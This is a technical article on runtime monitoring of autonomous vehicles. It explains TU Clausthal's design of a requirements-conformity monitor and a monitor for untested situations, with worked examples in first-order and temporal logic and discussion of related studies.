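# Runtime monitoring of autonomous systems against the behaviour tested in development

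## What runtime monitoring adds to testing

In runtime monitoring, a separate program observes a system while it operates and gives verdicts on what it observes. Engineers apply it to autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars and spacecraft, because these systems encounter more situations in service than anyone can test beforehand. A line of research at Clausthal University of Technology (TU Clausthal) in Germany combines a check of whether the system's requirements permit its action with a check of whether its present situation came up during its tests. Nearly all of this research concerns road vehicles.

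### Why passing the tests is not enough

A test shows what the system does in one situation. A pass is good evidence about that situation and weaker evidence about others. For a device with a few bounded inputs, engineers can choose tests that represent the untested situations well. This is harder for traffic, because roads, weather and other road users combine in endless ways, and other drivers can do something new.

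Car makers have traditionally tested prototypes by driving them on public roads and counting failures per kilometre. Mauritz (2019), in *Engineering of Safe Autonomous Vehicles through Seamless Integration*, a doctoral thesis from TU Clausthal, explains why this worked for emergency brake assistants but works poorly for autonomous driving. Testers of brake assistants looked only for braking without cause, but an autonomous car can also fail by not reacting to a real danger, and testers have to catch that too. Mauritz collects three estimates of the distance this would take: more than 240 million kilometres, 6.6 billion kilometres, and 8.8 billion miles (about 14 billion kilometres). These differ by a factor of nearly sixty, so they must rest on very different assumptions, and none deserves much trust as a number. Whatever the true distance, the manufacturer must repeat at least a third of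 the original effort after each change to the system.

Distance driven also doesn't measure the variety of situations a system has met. Mauritz points out that judging a system by its failure rate per kilometre means treating it as safe everywhere, even if it has only driven a straight country road with little traffic. Simulation helps, since engineers can stage rare events cheaply and repeat them, but they still have to think of the events. In Mauritz's study of a lane-change system, engineers tended to model the simplest scene that would trigger a lane change, with a single vehicle ahead of the test car, whereas real motorways were busier.

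Testing can miss a problem even in a situation it covers, because a pass means only that the system met the written criteria. TU Clausthal's *Dependable and Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a research poster, gives three reasons why unexpected critical scenarios occur: a learning system may conflict with its design specification, the description of the environment may be incomplete, and the specification may have gaps. Some gaps are deliberate, as when a team leaves snow out of the requirements for a vehicle that will work only in summer, and others are unintended, as when nobody thought of a mattress lying on the road.

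Developers can reduce the problem by designing a system to operate only in certain conditions, such as on motorways in daylight without snow. These conditions are its *operational design domain*. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, note that systems at levels 3 and 4 of the standard SAE scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), may drive themselves only while such conditions hold. The domain still contains an endless number of particular situations, so a car can be well inside it and face an arrangement of vehicles that no tester staged.

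### What the monitor sees

A *runtime monitor* is a program that observes a system while it operates and gives verdicts on what it observes. It covers whatever happens in the current run, including cases that engineers did not pick in advance for the test campaign, but it proves nothing about future drives. Engineers can also run a monitor on recordings of past drives, which is useful for analysis but too late to prevent anything that went wrong.

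The *monitored function* is the part of the system whose inputs and outputs the monitor reads. In a self-driving car, software first turns sensor readings into a description of the road and the objects on it. A planning function then chooses a manoeuvre, which other software turns into steering and braking. A monitor attached to the planning function reads the description that goes in and the manoeuvre that comes out, and treats the function itself as a black box. Mauritz insists on this arrangement because adding monitoring code to the function would mean that the software on the road was no longer the software that passed the tests. For a similar reason, the monitor must not disturb the function's timing when the two share a processor.

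The choice of which function to monitor also determines which errors the monitor cannot detect. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a billboard with a picture of a car on it, which perception software may mistake for a real car. A monitor on the planning function treats the reported car as real, so it flags no error when the vehicle brakes.

### Two checks on one manoeuvre

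Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a delivery van parked at the kerb on a residential street. The requirements permit the car to cross the centre line and pass only if the oncoming lane is clear for the distance it needs. In the tests, the car passed parked vans on empty streets and waited behind them while cars and cyclists came the other way.

The *qualitative monitor* uses the description of the street to derive the manoeuvres that the requirements permit, and compares the car's planned manoeuvre with them. It raises an alarm if, for example, the car starts to pull out while a cyclist is approaching. Mauritz also states this comparison as a formal correctness condition. The *quantitative monitor* checks the situation, regardless of what the car does. It compares the description of the street with the *tested-situation set*, a stored collection of situations from passed tests, and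 raises an alarm when it finds no match.

With a second van on the opposite side, only a narrow gap remains. No vehicle is approaching and the requirements permit the car to pass, so the qualitative monitor raises no alarm. The quantitative monitor flags the situation because nobody tested the planning function with obstacles on both sides. The function's action may be fine, or the rule about oncoming traffic may be insufficient for such a street. Mauritz argues that a requirements check is not enough on its own because it verifies how the action relates to the input, but not whether the developers ever considered that input. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021), a later paper on the same architecture, explicitly states that the qualitative monitor judges correctness on the assumption that the situation conforms to the requirements specification.

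The car can also make an error in a situation that resembles a tested one. For example, it may pull out as the cyclist approaches, even though it passed a test of the same situation. This can happen because the stored description is simplified, so two moments that match in it may still give the function different detailed values. Software that continues to learn may also respond differently to the same values. The quantitative monitor raises no alarm because the situation matches a tested one, so only the check on the action catches the error.

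Mauritz expects the quantitative monitor to flag some situations that the system handles correctly, and counts these as false positives. Cases in which something is wrong and neither monitor raises an alarm are more worrying. Both monitors describe a scene using only the terms in the requirements, so neither can detect something the requirements omit. Suppose a ball rolls out from behind the van, and the requirements mention vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians but not balls. The monitors' description of the street leaves out the ball. The scene then matches one in the tested-situation set and does not break the rule about oncoming traffic, so neither monitor raises an alarm.

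### Two meanings of "tested behaviour"

Mauritz's design uses a record of situations and a set of rules taken from the requirements. It does not store actions from the tests for a monitor to compare with current actions, although the poster from TU Clausthal suggests such a store by setting a system's "observed behaviour" beside its "tested behaviour".

During development, the rules serve as a *test oracle*, the means of deciding whether a test passed. On the road, the qualitative monitor applies the same rules. The tested-situation set records the situations that arose in tests, but not what the car did in them.

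Anyone judging a claim that a car "behaves as tested" needs to know whether the car was compared with its rules or with the record of its tests. A match with the rules means that the car is doing something its requirements permit, possibly something it never did in any test. If the comparison was with the record, the claim means only that the tests included the car's current situation, and its action could still be wrong.

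Because the same rules are used twice, a mistaken rule that lets a bad test result through during development also lets the same behaviour through on the road. Mauritz therefore has a test engineer judge each test as well, and adds the test's situations to the record only if the engineer and the oracle both accept the result. The engineer can notice things that the rules do not cover. In two of Mauritz's tests, for instance, the car broke no rule but never behaved as the test required.

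The "quantitative" in "quantitative monitor" refers to how much of the world the tests covered. The *quantitative scope* is the set of contexts for which developers have established that the system is correct and safe, and the monitor classifies each context as tested or untested. Mauritz calls a property qualitative because a system either satisfies it or violates it, with no probabilities involved.

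Signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how signals such as speed may change over time, uses "quantitative verdict" differently, to mean a number that expresses how far a signal satisfies or violates a requirement. Under a speed limit of 50 km/h, a car at 45 km/h satisfies the requirement by a margin of 5, and a car at 60 km/h violates it by 10. Mauritz notes the difference from a related logic that adds spatial relations. A large margin does not show that anyone tested the situation.

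### From safety cages to function and anomaly monitors

Before the Clausthal work, Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues (2011) proposed a vehicle software architecture with "adaptive software safety cages" in *Safe automotive software*. They were responding to ISO 26262, then an upcoming safety standard for vehicle electronics, under which complex driver-assistance software could be very hard or even impossible to certify. In Mauritz's summary, a cage infers the current driving situation from data such as speed and GPS position, then restricts or blocks a function's output if it is implausible in that situation. Heckemann and colleagues expected the architecture to make formal verification possible and, with data from several sensors, to lighten the safety requirements on the control system itself.

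ISO 26262 deals mainly with components that break, but an autonomous car can have an accident with every component working, for example because its perception software does not recognise an object in its path. Aniculaesei, Grieser and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Holistic Software Systems Engineering Approach for Dependable Autonomous Systems*, went further and argued that engineers will no longer be able to guarantee dependability in advance by testing or formal proof. They proposed combining development methods with methods that work during operation. Their *dependability cage* examines the system's internal behaviour and its surroundings and, as Mauritz describes it, records unknown situations so that developers can improve the system. Mauritz's summary of the 2011 design mentions no such record. The 2018 paper presented some early results, but it was a vision paper meant mainly to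 set a research agenda.

Mauritz's thesis, examined in June 2019, gave a detailed design and a case study on a motorway lane-change assistant. Mauritz says some of its contents had already appeared in the 2018 paper, so the dates are slightly misleading about who came first.

In 2023 Aniculaesei and colleagues reported on VanAssist, a parcel-delivery project whose qualitative monitor checked for obstacles in the vehicle's braking path and for blurred camera images. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (2023) covers another delivery project, LogiSmile. Neither project built the quantitative monitor, so neither provides evidence that it works on the road.

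Aslam and colleagues implemented both monitors in 2026, renaming the qualitative monitor the *function monitor* and the quantitative monitor the *anomaly monitor*. They also moved the checks from the whole driving system to its perception software. Their function monitor compares the outputs of several perception models, and their anomaly monitor looks for objects unlike those in the models' training data. A model may have trained on thousands of pictures of wheelchairs without anyone testing how the vehicle behaves near one, so when a paper on this architecture calls a scene "known", it is worth checking whether that means known from training or from tests.

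### Which runtime checks developers use

Evidence on practice outside this research group is limited and rather old. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, June 2025) reports a survey of practitioners conducted between April and June 2019. Thirty-four respondents answered the question about runtime checks, and each could pick several methods. The paper reports 29% for monitoring the values and ranges of variables, 21% for monitoring requirements, and 16% for checking that commanded actions had their intended effects. It describes these figures as shares of respondents, but they are probably shares of all the methods picked, because the percentages on a companion question that also allowed several answers add up to almost exactly 100.

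Across the whole survey, only 9% of respondents worked in the automotive industry, compared with 40% in the space industry. Only 12% of the autonomous components respondents described used machine learning.

Checking requirements at runtime is close to what the qualitative monitor does. None of the three leading methods establishes whether a situation came up in testing. A range check comes closest, because it can reject a speed or distance outside the values that developers planned for. But it checks one variable at a time, and an untested situation is often an unusual combination of ordinary values, like the street with a van on each side. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey to find out how practice has changed since 2019.

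## Choosing what to monitor and writing requirements it can check

### Drawing the boundary of the function

Before writing checks, the team has to decide where the monitored function begins and ends. It can monitor only a planning function or include some of the perception or control software. Simulation limits how much it can include. A simulator cannot use a real radar, because a virtual road has nothing for radio waves to bounce off, so it uses a model of the radar, along with models of the brakes, engine and steering. Only the software between these models runs in the simulator exactly as it will on the road. Mauritz requires the monitor to read the function's inputs and outputs within this software.

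Suppose a team has the monitor read brake pressure. On the road, a sensor measures it. The simulator, however, may use a single model of the brakes, tyres and road surface that calculates the car's new position directly from the braking command, without calculating brake pressure. The team would then have to build a more detailed model and show that its pressure values match those of real brakes.

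The function must also contain the same components in simulation and on the road, or the recorded tests no longer apply to it. Everything outside the function needs separate checks. In Mauritz's simulations, the lane-change assistant received the exact positions of surrounding vehicles instead of noisy sensor data, so passing a simulated test gave no evidence of how well the radar or cameras worked.

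The interfaces have to supply every quantity used in the requirements. Mauritz's team had rules about motorway ramps but no interface that reported where the ramps were, so the monitor couldn't apply the rules properly. It therefore makes sense to choose interfaces and requirements together. Choosing them early also makes sense, because car makers keep vehicle computers as cheap as they can, which leaves little capacity for monitoring data that nobody planned for.

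### Four conditions on the monitor

Mauritz takes four conditions from earlier work on runtime monitoring:

- *Dependability*: the system with the monitor is at least as dependable as the system alone.
- *Functionality*: the monitor does not add, change or remove anything the system does.
- *Schedulability*: the monitor does not make the system miss its deadlines.
- *Certifiability*: the monitor does not require changes to the system's source code.

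To meet the schedulability condition, a team can put the monitor on its own processor or run it only when a shared processor is idle. It can also run the monitor less often than the function, for example every third cycle, but the monitor may then miss a brief unsafe output. Reading data that already travels between components helps with certifiability.

The monitor may break these conditions only when the system has violated its specification, since bringing the car to a safe state then matters more. In practice, a monitor intervenes when it detects a violation, and the detection can be mistaken. If a badly written rule triggers the brakes while the car is driving correctly, the monitor breaks the functionality condition by changing the behaviour of a working system. Mauritz also allows an alarm about an untested situation to start a safety response, which the exception as worded doesn't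 cover.

### Selecting the requirements

In Mauritz's method, domain and safety experts choose which requirements to monitor from the system's full specification, preferring those that concern safety. Many requirements are unsuitable for monitoring. The lane-change assistant's specification, for example, says that the car must not change lanes below 10 m/s, which a monitor can check at any moment. It also says that the assistant must misjudge whether a lane change is possible less than once in a billion hours, which a monitor cannot check on any one drive, and that the display must be "visually appealing", which it cannot check at all.

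Choosing what to monitor can also reveal conflicts between requirements. The same specification requires the assistant to be able to change lanes in a traffic jam moving at less than 5 m/s, and to be able to prevent lane changes when the car is slower than 10 m/s. These requirements are compatible as descriptions of abilities but conflict as rules for a monitor, because any lane change in such a jam would set off an alarm.

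Expert judgement leaves open whether the selected requirements are enough. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, propose to justify the selection from the *safety case*, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to put into service. For each claim in the argument, engineers ask what could happen in operation that would defeat it. They then define something to watch, a criterion for judging it, and a trigger. Their example is a car's object detection software:

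| What could defeat the claim | What to watch | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Detection is worse than in the tests | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | 10% above the rate in the tests |
| The detection software has changed | Software version | An unapproved version is running |
| The vehicle no longer matches the test platform | Changes to sensors or processors | Notice of a modification |
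| The camera is out of calibration | Time since last calibration | More than six months |

"Monitor" is used broadly here because some of these checks are maintenance records. The software version and hardware checks are useful for any monitor that relies on a record of tests, because they show when the record no longer applies. The method can only be as complete as the safety case and the engineers' imagination. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate the method with a simplified example and leave trials by independent engineers to future work.

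The pedestrian row has a practical difficulty: a car that fails to detect a pedestrian normally has no record of the failure. The same difficulty affects Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, who attach a numerical degree of confidence to each claim. Their detector found 2,334 traffic cones in tests and missed 106. With *r* successes, *s* failures and a constant *W* = 2 for initial ignorance, they calculate:

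belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), uncertainty = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

This gives about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.001, which they then adjust to allow for doubts about the test data. During operation, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones that the detector misses in each frame. A share above the threshold counts as a violation and immediately lowers confidence in the claim, while a run without violations gradually raises it. The demonstration took place in a simulator, where the true position of every cone is available, but engineers would need a substitute for that information on a real road.

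*Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large project can find such substitutes. Safety engineers start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian on a crossing, and ask for the probability that the car fails to detect one. Nobody can measure that directly, so the perception software's developers suggest related quantities, such as the model's uncertainty estimates, the time of day, the weather and the car's speed. The developers also propose quantities based on faults they know about, such as an overheating camera or a plastic bag over the lens. Coordinators merge the proposals into one log, with a description, unit and range of values for each, and system architects work out whether the vehicle can supply the data.

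Schubert and colleagues applied this process in a German research project with around 40 institutions. The process does not cover how to choose thresholds, and they admit that their documentation of design decisions was not fully traceable. They assume that companies such as Zoox and Waymo have their own processes, but found no public ones.

A team can also start from a hazard analysis instead of a finished safety case. *UniSTPA* (2025) does this for end-to-end driving, where a learned model handles most of the steps from sensor data to driving decisions. It derives three monitors, which check the car's motion, the quality of its perception and the plausibility of its planned path.

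Each requirement should be specific enough to build a monitor from, whatever method produced it. For each monitored condition, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends recording the assumption behind it, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. Most of the lane-change rules in Mauritz's thesis give a signal, a threshold and a forbidden action, but no update rate or deadline.

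### From a sentence to a formula

Mauritz's worked example starts from a requirement that the assistant, when changing to the left lane, "consider" objects approaching from behind on the neighbouring lane at a relative velocity of at least 5 m/s. A monitor that sees only inputs and outputs cannot check whether software has considered something. The requirement presumably means that the car must not change lanes in front of such an object, and an engineer has to write that explicitly.

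To bring out hidden assumptions like this one, Mauritz rewrites each requirement in a fixed pattern. It begins with an action that the system must or must not take, followed by "if" and one or more conditions. Each condition concerns one property of one subject. The example becomes "No lane change to the left lane if", followed by three conditions that must all hold:

| Subject | Property | Verb | Relation | Object or value |
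|---|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle | position | is | on | the left neighbour lane |
| vehicle | position | is | behind | the car |
| vehicle | relative velocity | is | more than | 5 m/s |

The "at least" in the original requirement includes a vehicle closing at exactly 5 m/s, but the "more than" in the rewritten version excludes it. Mauritz later includes that case again, without comment, by sorting relative velocities into two abstract values, LOWER and HIGHER, and counting 5.0 as HIGHER. The difference hardly matters for a speed, but the same mistake in a rule about whole numbers, such as "at least two free lanes", would change what the car may do.

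The next step is to turn the pattern into *first-order logic*, a formal language that can make statements about all objects of a kind, or about some object of that kind. With *x* for a lane and *y* for a vehicle, the rule is:

∀*x* ( ∃*y* ( On(*y*, *x*) ∧ Behind(*y*, car) ∧ RelativeVelocity(*y*, car) = HIGHER ) → ¬LaneChange(*x*) )

The formula means that, for every lane *x*, the car must not change to lane *x* if any vehicle *y* on that lane is behind the car and closing at 5 m/s or more. Since *x* can be any lane, the formula also covers changes to the right, which the original sentence did not.

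Mauritz's final formula leaves out the "behind" condition, so a vehicle ahead in the left lane and pulling away at 6 m/s would also block the lane change, although it poses no danger. The formula also replaces the original requirement's "objects" with vehicles. In the thesis's example hierarchy of types, trucks and bicycles are separate from vehicles, so the formula, read strictly, would let the car pull out in front of a fast truck.

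The rule has to cover all vehicles because any of them could turn out to matter. If the monitor checked only the nearest vehicle behind, it could miss a motorcycle coming up quickly behind a slow car. A simpler logic, without variables for individual objects, could express only whether certain zones around the car are occupied. Even separate statements that some vehicle is in the left lane, some vehicle is behind and some vehicle is closing fast would not be enough, because three different harmless vehicles could make them true. The variable *y* ties the three conditions to one vehicle. The check is still practical because perception reports a finite number of vehicles in each cycle, and the program can go through them one by one.

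A requirement can be translated correctly and still be a poor one. The 5 m/s rule does not include distance, so it forbids a lane change in front of a vehicle that is 300 m behind and closing at 6 m/s, which would take 50 seconds to catch up. It also permits a lane change in front of a vehicle that is 5 m behind and closing at 4 m/s, which would take just over a second. Other requirements may cover the second case.

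### Rules about time

The monitor evaluates the formula afresh in each processing cycle, perhaps every 10 milliseconds, using only that cycle's inputs. Another of the assistant's requirements is that the indicator must flash for at least one second before the car starts to move sideways. A formula of this kind cannot check that, because the inputs at the start of the movement show that the indicator is on but not how long it has been on. An engineer can either add a timer to the monitor's inputs or write the rule in *temporal logic*, whose operators let the rule refer to earlier or later moments.

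Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, use linear temporal logic, which treats time as a sequence of steps. They work from the law to a program in four stages: they derive safety requirements from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, reword them in structured sentences, translate these into formulas, and write the code. Two distances from the stop line matter. *S* is the minimum distance the car needs to stop safely, and *P* is the greatest distance from which it can still cross the junction before amber ends. With *d* for the car's current distance and words in place of the usual symbols, the formulas are:

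- Always( (red or amber) and *d* = *S* → Next( brake gently ) )
- Always( green one step ago and amber now, and *P* < *d* < *S* → Next( emergency braking ) )
- Always( green one step ago and amber now, and *d* ≤ *P* → Next( drive on ) )

"Always" means at every step, and "Next" means at the following step. The monitor detects that the light has just changed by checking for "green one step ago and amber now", which a formula about a single moment could not express.

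The emergency-braking rule applies in the *dilemma zone*, where the car is too close to stop safely but too far away to cross before the light turns red. Suppose a car travels at 70 km/h, reacts in a tenth of a second and brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², and amber lasts three seconds. The car needs about 65 m to stop and covers about 58 m before red, so the dilemma zone lies between 58 and 65 m from the line. Emergency braking can help there only if *S* assumes gentler braking than the brakes can deliver. The Vienna Convention lets a vehicle pass an amber light when it cannot stop safely, so braking hard in this zone is a design choice that goes beyond the law, and it could surprise the driver behind.

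At 50 km/h, the same assumptions give a stopping distance of about 34 m and a passing distance of about 42 m, and the formulas conflict. If the light turns amber when the car is 40 m away, the car must drive on. About half a second later it is 34 m away, the light is still amber, and the car must brake gently. Each formula is sensible on its own, so a team has to check its formulas against one another as well as against the law.

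The published code differs enough from the formulas that analysing the formulas would reveal little about the program that runs. A moving car is almost never at exactly distance *S* when the monitor takes a reading, so the program tests whether the distance is *S* or more, with a small offset. It also replaces "red or amber" with "red or red-and-amber", the phase just before green. This happens to remove the conflict at 50 km/h, because plain amber no longer triggers gentle braking, but a car far from the junction gets no instruction to slow down until the light is red.

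In 100 simulated runs at 30, 50 and 70 km/h, Aniculaesei and Elhajji found no violations of traffic light rules, and they report reaction times of 40 to 65 milliseconds. They designed these runs as approaches to a red light on straight roads, so the results are weak evidence about the two rules for a light that has just changed. In a separate test, the system detected the relevant traffic light at every distance up to 76 m, but within 25 m it also classified lights for other lanes as relevant. Below 10 m, it did so with three or four at a time. If the monitor checks "red" against a light for another lane, it can give a wrong verdict even when the formula is correct.

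In *Towards Runtime Monitoring of Complex System Requirements for Autonomous Driving Functions*, Grundt, Köhne and colleagues (2022) draw rules about whole manoeuvres as charts, so that lawyers and psychologists can discuss them without reading formulas. In their example, a car must move to the left lane, pass an obstacle and return within 45 seconds, while keeping a safe distance. The chart shows this as four pictures in sequence, and the monitor tracks which ones the car's situation has matched so far. Ten seconds in, the car may have neither completed the manoeuvre nor broken the rule, so the monitor needs a third verdict, "inconclusive", besides "satisfying" and "violating". Grundt and colleagues tried this on example runs in a simulator, and their institution, the German Aerospace Center (DLR), has since developed the method into an experimental proof of concept. According to DLR's *Scenario-based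 Monitoring*, there initially had to be matching data for everything a specification mentions, the same constraint that Mauritz's team met with the motorway ramps.

### When the requirement itself is wrong

One of the lane-change assistant's safety requirements was to prevent a lane change if the car was more than 0.4 m from the centre of its lane, presumably so that the car would start from a settled position. But a car has to move more than 0.4 m from the centre of its lane to change lanes, so in Mauritz's simulation the monitor flagged every lane change as unsafe, including the correct ones. Mauritz then changed the requirement to exclude lane changes already under way.

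The rule concerned the moment when a lane change begins. A formula about a single moment cannot distinguish a car that is about to start from one that is halfway across, unless one of the inputs marks the difference. In temporal logic, the rule could be: always, if the car was not changing lanes one step ago and is changing lanes now, its distance from the centre is at most 0.4 m.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models, could do some of this translation by turning requirements into candidate monitors. Those monitors would then need checking against the properties they came from. Such a check should catch the missing "behind" in the 5 m/s formula, but it would have missed the error in the 0.4 m rule, because the monitor matched a requirement that was itself wrong. Mauritz found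 that error only by running the monitor on lane changes known to be safe.

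## Comparing the system's action with the permitted actions

Once engineers have turned the requirements into formulas, the qualitative monitor evaluates the formulas in every processing cycle and compares the result with the system's next action. Mauritz describes this comparison with four maps, which are functions that turn one kind of description into another.

### The four maps

The *system function*, f_S, is the function being monitored. The *input abstraction*, f_I, simplifies its detailed input into an *abstract situation*, which contains only the properties that the requirements mention. The *output abstraction*, f_O, simplifies its output into an *abstract action* in the same way. The *abstract function*, f_A, takes an abstract situation and returns the set of abstract actions that the requirements permit in it.

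| Map | Takes | Returns | In the lane-change assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_I | Detailed input | Abstract situation | Each vehicle's lane, relative position and relative velocity, in a few broad categories |
| f_S | Detailed input | Detailed output | A target point for the car to drive towards |
| f_O | Detailed output | Abstract action | The lane that contains the target point: Left, Ego (the car's own lane) or Right |
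| f_A | Abstract situation | Set of permitted abstract actions | Some of these three lanes |

The system behaves correctly if it satisfies this condition:

f_O(f_S(x)) ∈ f_A(f_I(x)) for every input x

The function's action, once simplified, must be among the actions that the requirements permit in the simplified situation. A component called the *conformity oracle* checks this and returns true or false.

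The condition covers every possible input, but a running monitor checks it only for the inputs that occur. A monitor that checks every 10 milliseconds makes 360,000 checks in an hour of driving. Even if all of them pass, the system could violate the condition on the next input. Engineers would need a proof about the function itself to show that the condition holds for every input.

Both sides of the condition use the same x, so the monitor has to pair each output with the input that produced it. Suppose a vehicle approaching from behind accelerates while the planner is calculating, raising its closing speed from 4.9 to 5.1 m/s. If the monitor checks the planner's lane change against the newer input, it reports a violation of the 5 m/s rule, even though the lane change complied with the rule for the input the planner received.

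### One processing cycle

Suppose a car is driving at 30 m/s in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway. A slower car is 50 m ahead in the same lane, at 25 m/s, and a faster one is 40 m behind in the left lane, at 37 m/s. The monitor has only the 5 m/s rule, which forbids a change into a lane where a vehicle is approaching from behind at a relative velocity of 5 m/s or more. One cycle then runs as follows:

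1. f_I describes the car ahead as Ego, Before, LOWER, because its relative velocity is −5 m/s. It describes the car behind as Left, Behind, HIGHER, because that car is closing at 7 m/s.
2. f_A starts with all three lanes and strikes out any that a rule forbids. The car behind meets the conditions of the 5 m/s rule, so Left goes and {Ego, Right} remains.
3. f_S chooses a target point in the middle lane, to follow the slower car.
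4. f_O reduces this target point to Ego.
5. The conformity oracle finds Ego in {Ego, Right} and returns true.

If f_S instead chooses a target point in the left lane, to overtake, f_O gives Left. The permitted set is still {Ego, Right}, so the oracle returns false and the monitor raises an alarm.

The right lane stays in the set only because the example has a single rule. German law generally forbids overtaking on the right on a motorway, and a real monitor would need a formula for that rule too.

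In Mauritz's formula, the target lane variable can take any of the three values, including Ego, the car's own lane. Read literally, the formula removes Ego from the permitted lanes whenever a vehicle approaches fast from behind in that lane, and the monitor then raises an alarm because the car stays there. Mauritz describes all the assistant's rules as restrictions on lane changes, so the program presumably skips the car's own lane.

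### Why the abstract function returns a set

The system function has to choose one action, so it must predict what other drivers will do and compare the options. In Mauritz's assistant, several plans can be equally good, and the choice between them is then arbitrary. A monitor that calculated a single correct action would have to repeat all this work, and it would raise an alarm whenever it broke a tie differently from the system. If the monitor instead returns the set of permitted actions, it only has to apply the rules. With *n* formulas of at most *m* conditions each, Mauritz gives a worst case of *n* × *m* evaluations per cycle, although checking a condition for every nearby vehicle multiplies that number.

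*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) applies the same idea to a car's speed. Its monitor for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front, divides a curve of speed against distance into four regions. The possible actions are accelerate, cruise, decelerate, brake and stop, and each successive region permits fewer of them.

Some monitors don't list actions. Aniculaesei and colleagues built an obstacle check for a delivery vehicle that represents the vehicle's behaviour as the shape of a zone, which the monitor calculates from the speed and steering angle. Aslam and colleagues keep the names "abstract behavior function" and "conformity oracle" for their perception monitor, but their function calculates such a zone, and their oracle compares the objects that different perception models report inside it.

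Another advantage of a simple set of permitted actions is that engineers can examine it on its own. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) points out that they can usually verify a monitor's specification separately from the system. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, does this for Autoware, an open-source driving platform. Autoware's controller steers the car towards a series of waypoints along a planned path. Ishii replaces its detailed calculations with a model that permits any steering and acceleration within certain limits. For a waypoint *x* metres ahead and *y* metres to the left, the limits on the curvature *k* of the car's path are:

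|*k*|ε ≤ 1 and |*k*(*x*² + *y*² − ε²)/2 − *y*| < ε

Roughly, the waypoint has to lie within a margin ε of the arc the car is following. If the waypoint is 10 m ahead and 1 m to the left, and the margin is 0.2 m, the car may follow any arc with a radius between about 42 and 63 m. Further limits ensure that the car has enough distance to reach the right speed.

Ishii used a computer proof assistant to prove that a car which stays within these limits keeps the waypoint within the margin and, if it reaches the waypoint, does so at a speed in the target range. Ishii then checked recordings of Autoware in simulation against the limits. The proof covers only how well the car follows its planned path, so if that path leads into another vehicle, a controller that stays within the limits will drive the car into that vehicle.

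Rules can also require an action instead of forbidding one. If there are few possible actions, f_A can remove all the others. If there are infinitely many, the program cannot list them, so Mauritz keeps one set of required actions and another of forbidden ones. The oracle accepts an action from the required set or, if that set is empty, any action that is not forbidden.

If one rule requires a change to the left and another requires a change to the right, no action satisfies both. The required set is then empty, and the oracle proceeds as if no rule required anything. Mauritz recognises that an empty set means the requirements are inconsistent, but the program has to report the conflict before the oracle uses the set.

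### The same check in simulation and on the road

When Mauritz's monitor is used as a test oracle in simulation, a test passes the automatic check only if the conformity oracle returns true in every cycle. On the road, a single "false" from the conformity oracle can start a safety response, and the monitor logs the abstract situation and those that led up to it.

The timing of the monitor's verdict matters more on the road. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) proves that a system can recover from a bad control choice if the monitor catches the choice before it takes effect and a fallback action replaces it. The proof does not cover actions that have already had a permanent physical effect.

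Engineers also use simulation to test the monitor itself, by comparing its verdicts with their own. When the verdicts differ, the fault may be in the system, the test case or the monitor. If the monitor applies its rules correctly and the system works as it should, Mauritz concludes that the requirements need revision. This conclusion holds only if the engineers judged the test correctly. Mauritz would let the monitor judge tests unsupervised only after enough of these comparisons.

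A monitor that passes this validation on exact simulated positions can still be unreliable with real sensors, whose measurements fluctuate. If a vehicle is closing at a steady 4.9 m/s and the measurement error is up to ±0.2 m/s, the readings range from 4.7 to 5.1 m/s. The abstract value then switches between LOWER and HIGHER, and the left lane is repeatedly added to and removed from the permitted set although nothing on the road has changed.

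### When the abstraction merges safe and unsafe cases

The verdict is worth little if the abstraction discards something that matters for safety. Mauritz therefore requires the abstraction to be sound. Let c_S be the correct safety judgement of a detailed description and c_A the judgement of an abstract one. For any two detailed descriptions s₁ and s₂, and with f standing for either abstraction, the condition is:

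c_A(f(s₁)) = c_A(f(s₂)) ⇔ c_S(s₁) = c_S(s₂)

That is, two cases must receive the same judgement after simplification exactly when they should receive the same judgement before it. If a safe case and an unsafe one have the same abstract description, c_A must assign them the same judgement, and the condition fails.

The 5 m/s rule on its own fails in this way. Suppose the car is about to move left, and a vehicle in the left lane is 3 m behind and closing at 4.9 m/s. It will draw level in about 0.6 seconds, so pulling out is dangerous. If the same vehicle is 60 m behind, it needs about 12 seconds. f_I returns Left, Behind, LOWER in both cases, because the zone behind the car extends as far as its sensors reach. f_A permits the lane change both times, and the oracle accepts it.

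The output abstraction can fail too. It reduces the target point to a lane and discards the speed that goes with it, so a gentle lane change and a violent swerve can both be classified as Left.

As written, the condition only compares pairs of cases, so it would hold even if c_A judged every safe case unsafe and every unsafe case safe. Mauritz writes that the abstraction must preserve the judgement. The condition c_A(f(s)) = c_S(s) for every s would express this directly.

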